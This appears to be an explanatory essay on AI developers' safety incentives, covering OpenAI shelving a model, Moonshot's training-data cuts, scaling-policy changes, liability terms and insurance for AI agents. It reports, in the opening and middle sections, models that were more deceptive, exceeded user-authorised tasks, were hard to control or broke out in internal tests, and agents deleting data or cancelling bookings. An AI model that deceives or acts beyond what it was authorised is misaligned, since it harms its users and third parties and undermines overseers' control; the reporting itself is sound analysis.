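Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) describes OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what people intend. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so it seems to have lost roughly a month of sales from its newest model.

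Pressure from customers could almost fully explain this case, because an agent that lies and exceeds its instructions will often damage the business paying for it. A test of a company's concern for third parties would be how it handled a model that served its customers perfectly and harmed only third parties. OpenAI has said that its stricter requirements are slowing its releases, but it has not said how much of the delay comes from risks of that kind.

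### Moonshot gives up part of a score

Moonshot, a Chinese developer, protected outsiders more directly by removing material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data before releasing the model in October 2026. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026).

Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights, the numbers that define it, so that anyone could run and modify a copy. A developer that keeps its weights private can watch for misuse and block it. Once the weights are public, users can train away a refusal to help with hacking, but they can't so easily restore knowledge the model never learned. Removing hacking material from the training data is therefore one of the few precautions that still work after release. It mostly protects potential victims of attacks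 who have no connection with Moonshot, while customers who use AI to test their own security get a slightly worse tool.

The previous model scored 33%, so by that comparison Moonshot kept about five-sixths of the improvement it could have had. Outsiders now face a model that is much better at hacking than the last one, though not as good as Moonshot could have built. Giving up the rest doesn't seem to have hurt the company's competitive position. In early December the model led all models with public weights on one independent index, as Raschka reports in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

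Moonshot said the precaution was meant to limit misuse. Liability is an unlikely reason, because American courts pose little threat to a Chinese company that gives its model away. Moonshot may have wanted to avoid trouble with governments, including foreign ones that could ban a model known for hacking, or its staff may have thought the precaution was right. In either case it required little sacrifice, so it is weak evidence of what Moonshot would have done if the same step had meant losing the lead.

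### Commitments that depend on rivals

Anthropic loosened its best-known safety commitment, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026. The company had promised to stop training more capable models if it couldn't show in advance that its safety measures were adequate. The new version replaced that promise with public goals and regular reports on risk. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said it made little sense to make such a commitment alone while competitors were advancing quickly. Anthropic still promises to delay development, but only if it believes both that it is ahead of its competitors and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

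OpenAI had made a similar change in April 2025. If a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements, provided it says so publicly and judges that doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

Both companies gave the reason one would expect from models of racing. The reason has some force as an argument against stopping alone, but it also means that the promises protect outsiders least when competition is closest. Two equally matched companies could each conclude that the other was ahead, and then neither would have to wait.

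The new reports gave outsiders something to check. In its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR tentatively agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was unlikely as of July 2026. METR agreed mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm, and gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. If METR is right, the protection that comes from the models' limited capability will weaken as they improve, unless Anthropic's methods improve faster.

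Anthropic said that about 6% of the computing it used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety work. It is hard to judge from this whether the company spends too little on safety, because the figure leaves out salaries and much safety work also improves the product. To call 6% too low, an economist would need to know how much harm another percentage point would prevent.

Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) reports that many employees at both companies no longer think their strongest internal models can be released safely. Both companies have had trouble controlling those models in tests. Some staff think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. The article gives no figure for "many", and employees who talk to journalists may be more worried than their colleagues. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements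 could slow releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. Most of the recorded break-ins came from models in internal tests, which supports Anthropic's last point.

### What Anthropic tells its investors

American law requires a company that sells shares to the public to describe what could go wrong. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that Anthropic used 93 of its prospectus's 335 pages to do so. SpaceX, which also develops AI, used 38 pages. Companies have a reason to list every danger they can think of, since investors can sue over risks they leave out. The length is therefore poor evidence of how likely Anthropic thinks the dangers are, and the company's account of its own incentives is more useful.

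Anthropic wrote that it believes the market will reward reliable and trustworthy AI. The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026) reports that the company also told investors that the returns on its safety spending are unclear and that safety competes with computing power and staff for limited funds. New models drive its customers' usage, so it considers overlapping releases "inherent to remaining at the frontier of AI development". In September it released a new Opus model ten days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a slower pace.

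Anthropic's computing contracts have made it more expensive for the company to delay a model. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts these commitments at $750 billion. Some of the contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand, while customers can cut their usage quickly. A missed payment on one agreement could put Anthropic in default on others. If such a company holds back a model for six months, it loses the model's revenue but must still make its payments. Its willingness to pause may therefore depend on contracts it signed years earlier, when it knew much less about the danger.

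These debts also affect whether victims could collect. Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation consists mostly of profits that investors expect in the future. If a catastrophe led governments to shut down the company's models, those profits would disappear, and victims would compete with computing suppliers for the money that remained. The company received about $79 billion in cash from the share sale, before fees, which is a better guide than the valuation to what it could pay in a crisis. That would cover any incident recorded so far, but not the $100 billion accident in the judgment-proof example.

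Anthropic also warned investors that a serious incident at any leading developer could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring in sweeping regulation. Suppose an accident costs each of five developers $10 billion in lost business. The developer that caused it bears only a fifth of the industry's loss, so developers have too little incentive to prevent even the harm they do to each other, though each has a reason to want its rivals inspected.

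According to Reuters' *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026), Anthropic expects that customers and users could bring claims over what agents do. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents* adds that the liability limits in Anthropic's contracts may not be "enforceable or adequate". Anthropic says it doesn't know whether courts will treat an agent's actions as a product, a service or something else, or when an agent can commit its user to a deal. Such uncertainty can make a company more cautious, because it might owe any amount. But managers who think the worst outcomes are unlikely may plan as though the company will owe almost nothing.

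### Who pays under a supply contract

Many of the contracts that now govern agents were designed for software that acts only when instructed. *Agentic AI* (2026), by the international law firm Clifford Chance, warns businesses that these contracts may no longer divide the risk fairly. Anthropic's commercial terms from January 2024, for example, make customers responsible for evaluating whether the model's outputs are suitable. That is reasonable for a draft letter, which someone can read before sending, but an agent can cancel a booking or delete a database before anyone can review the action.

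Terms for individual users assign the risk in much the same way. Anthropic forbids consumers from using its service, or the actions the service takes, to gain unauthorised access to any system. ConductAtlas, which analyses companies' terms, concludes that users of Claude's consumer service bear full responsibility for what it does on their behalf. On that reading, a user like Andrew would be responsible for the cancellation even though he could neither foresee nor reverse it.

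Business contracts commonly limit claims against the supplier to about a year's fees. Suppose a travel agency pays $50,000 a year for an AI agent that does $1 million of damage to a hotel chain's computers. If the hotel chain sues only the agency and wins the full amount, the agency can recover $50,000 from the developer and must bear the other $950,000 itself. The developer therefore pays for 5% of the harm. This limit rises with the price of the service, not with the danger it poses. An agent with access to payment systems may cost no more than one that drafts emails, and its developer would then owe no more if it failed.

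None of these terms bind the hotel, which could sue the developer directly. Outsiders have already sued developers of older AI. In 2024 a California court allowed a job applicant's discrimination case to proceed against Workday, whose software screens applications for employers. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* cites the case in explaining that AI agents aren't legal persons, so the law attributes their actions to the people or companies behind them. That doesn't settle whether the developer or the deployer must pay. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer law, has suggested that responsibility lies with whoever builds or instructs an agent. He also questioned whether an innocent user should have to pay for a result that nobody foresaw.

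### Insurers that leave AI out

Insurers' prices could in principle show how dangerous AI agents are, but many insurers would rather exclude AI risks than price them. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional wording that excludes generative AI from general liability cover. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for professional and management policies that applies to almost any use of AI. AIG and Great American also asked regulators for permission to exclude AI risks, although AIG said it had no immediate plans to do so.

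An insurer may refuse to cover AI agents because many could fail at once, even if the expected harm is small. Suppose it covers 10,000 businesses, and each has a 1% chance a year of a $1 million loss from its agent. If the failures are independent, the insurer pays out about $100 million a year, and rarely less than $80 million or more than $120 million. But suppose all the businesses use the same model, and a single fault has a 1% chance a year of causing that loss at all of them. The average payout is still $100 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $10 billion in a bad one, so it would need far more capital to offer the same cover. The failure of Waymo's cars during the San Francisco blackout was a small example of many copies failing together.

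When insurers exclude accidents caused by AI agents, a business that could afford the damages has more reason to supervise its agent, because it would have to pay them itself. A small business that couldn't afford them has little more to lose than before, and its victims lose the insurer that would have compensated them. Losses can also go unpaid when insurers disagree over which policy applies. The Casualty Actuarial Society gives the example of two agents working together, one of which reveals its owner's client work to the other. The claim might belong under professional liability insurance or cyber insurance, and each insurer could say the other should pay.

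### Policies written for agents

Specialist firms have begun to sell the cover that general insurers are dropping. Armilla, working with insurers at Lloyd's of London, launched a policy in 2025 that pays legal costs and damages when an AI tool performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. For example, the policy could pay if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% in Armilla's test to 85% later. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, where Trout works, tests agents against its own safety standard before insuring them. The voice company ElevenLabs bought a policy based on that standard in early 2026.

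Armilla's condition gives buyers a reason to keep a system from getting worse, but it does less for the victims of a system that works as expected. If an agent harmed one stranger in every 10,000 tasks during the assessment and still does so a year later, its performance hasn't fallen, so the person it harms may have a good claim against the business but no insurance to cover it. To protect outsiders, an assessment would have to count harm to them as a failure, and a customer paying for accurate answers may not ask for that.

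The new policies cover at most tens of millions of dollars, enough for a leaked database or a damaged computer system. Large developers have arranged more cover, but it is small compared with what they could owe. Press reports in October 2025 put OpenAI's cover for new AI risks at up to $300 million, though one source gave a much lower figure. Even $300 million is only 0.3% of the losses from a $100 billion accident. OpenAI and Anthropic had also considered setting aside investors' money to settle claims, and OpenAI had discussed creating a captive, an insurer owned by the company it insures.

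### When an insurer makes a company safer

In a model published in December 2025, Trout compares the carelessness that insurance encourages with what an insurer can do to prevent it. The insurer can charge more for risky conduct, inspect the company, make it bear part of each loss or refuse to insure it. The insurer has the most room to improve the company's conduct when the company was already taking too little care, for example because it couldn't pay for the damage from a disaster or was racing for market share.

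The worked example of the $100 million accident shows both effects. Suppose the company has only $20 million to lose and must pay for all the harm it can afford. The insurer charges exactly the expected cost of claims. (The figures are in millions of dollars.)

| Insurance | Care | Expected harm to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.41 | 7.07 |
| Full cover, same premium however careful the company is | 0 | 10.00 |
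| Same, but the company pays the first $20m of a loss | 0.41 | 7.07 |
| $50m of cover, premium follows care | 1.65 | 3.78 |
| Full cover, premium follows care | 2.16 | 3.16 |

Full cover at a flat premium is the worst arrangement for prevention, but it is the only one of the first three that guarantees victims full payment and leaves the company nothing to pay after an accident. If the premium depends on how much care the company takes, full cover leads it to spend the best amount on care, even though it could never pay for the accident itself. The company won't buy this cover willingly, because it would be paying for harm it could otherwise leave to the victims. Its costs would rise from $1.83 million (care and expected losses) to $5.32 million (care and premiums). This is one reason to make insurance compulsory, as Texas did with its oil producers' bonds.

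Compulsory insurance helps only if the insurer can tell a careful developer from a careless one. Petrol-station insurers could look at the age of a tank, but no insurer has decades of claims involving AI agents, and a developer can replace its model before a one-year policy expires. Trout also describes how some insurers charge too little to win business from competitors, while others teach clients to comply only on paper or to hide information that could help somebody sue the client. An AI insurer that rewarded developers for having a safety policy, without checking whether it worked, could leave third parties worse off than if there were no insurer.

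Trout therefore opposes a broad insurance requirement that any policy from any insurer would satisfy. Trout instead proposes requiring a few leading developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a single specialised insurer that they own together. Pure captives wouldn't qualify. A developer that insures itself through its own subsidiary has nobody independent to refuse it cover or raise its premium. Under joint ownership, each developer would help pay for the others' disasters and so would want to inspect their work. A single insurer would also face no competitive pressure to charge too little.

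American nuclear operators already share losses in a similar way. If the damages from an accident exceed the plant's own insurance, every operator must contribute up to about $160 million for each of its reactors, or some $15 billion in total across roughly 95 reactors. There are far fewer leading AI developers, so each would have to promise much more to create a fund of the same size. And if Anthropic is right that one serious incident would damage the whole industry, the other members would lose customers and investors just when they had to pay into the fund.
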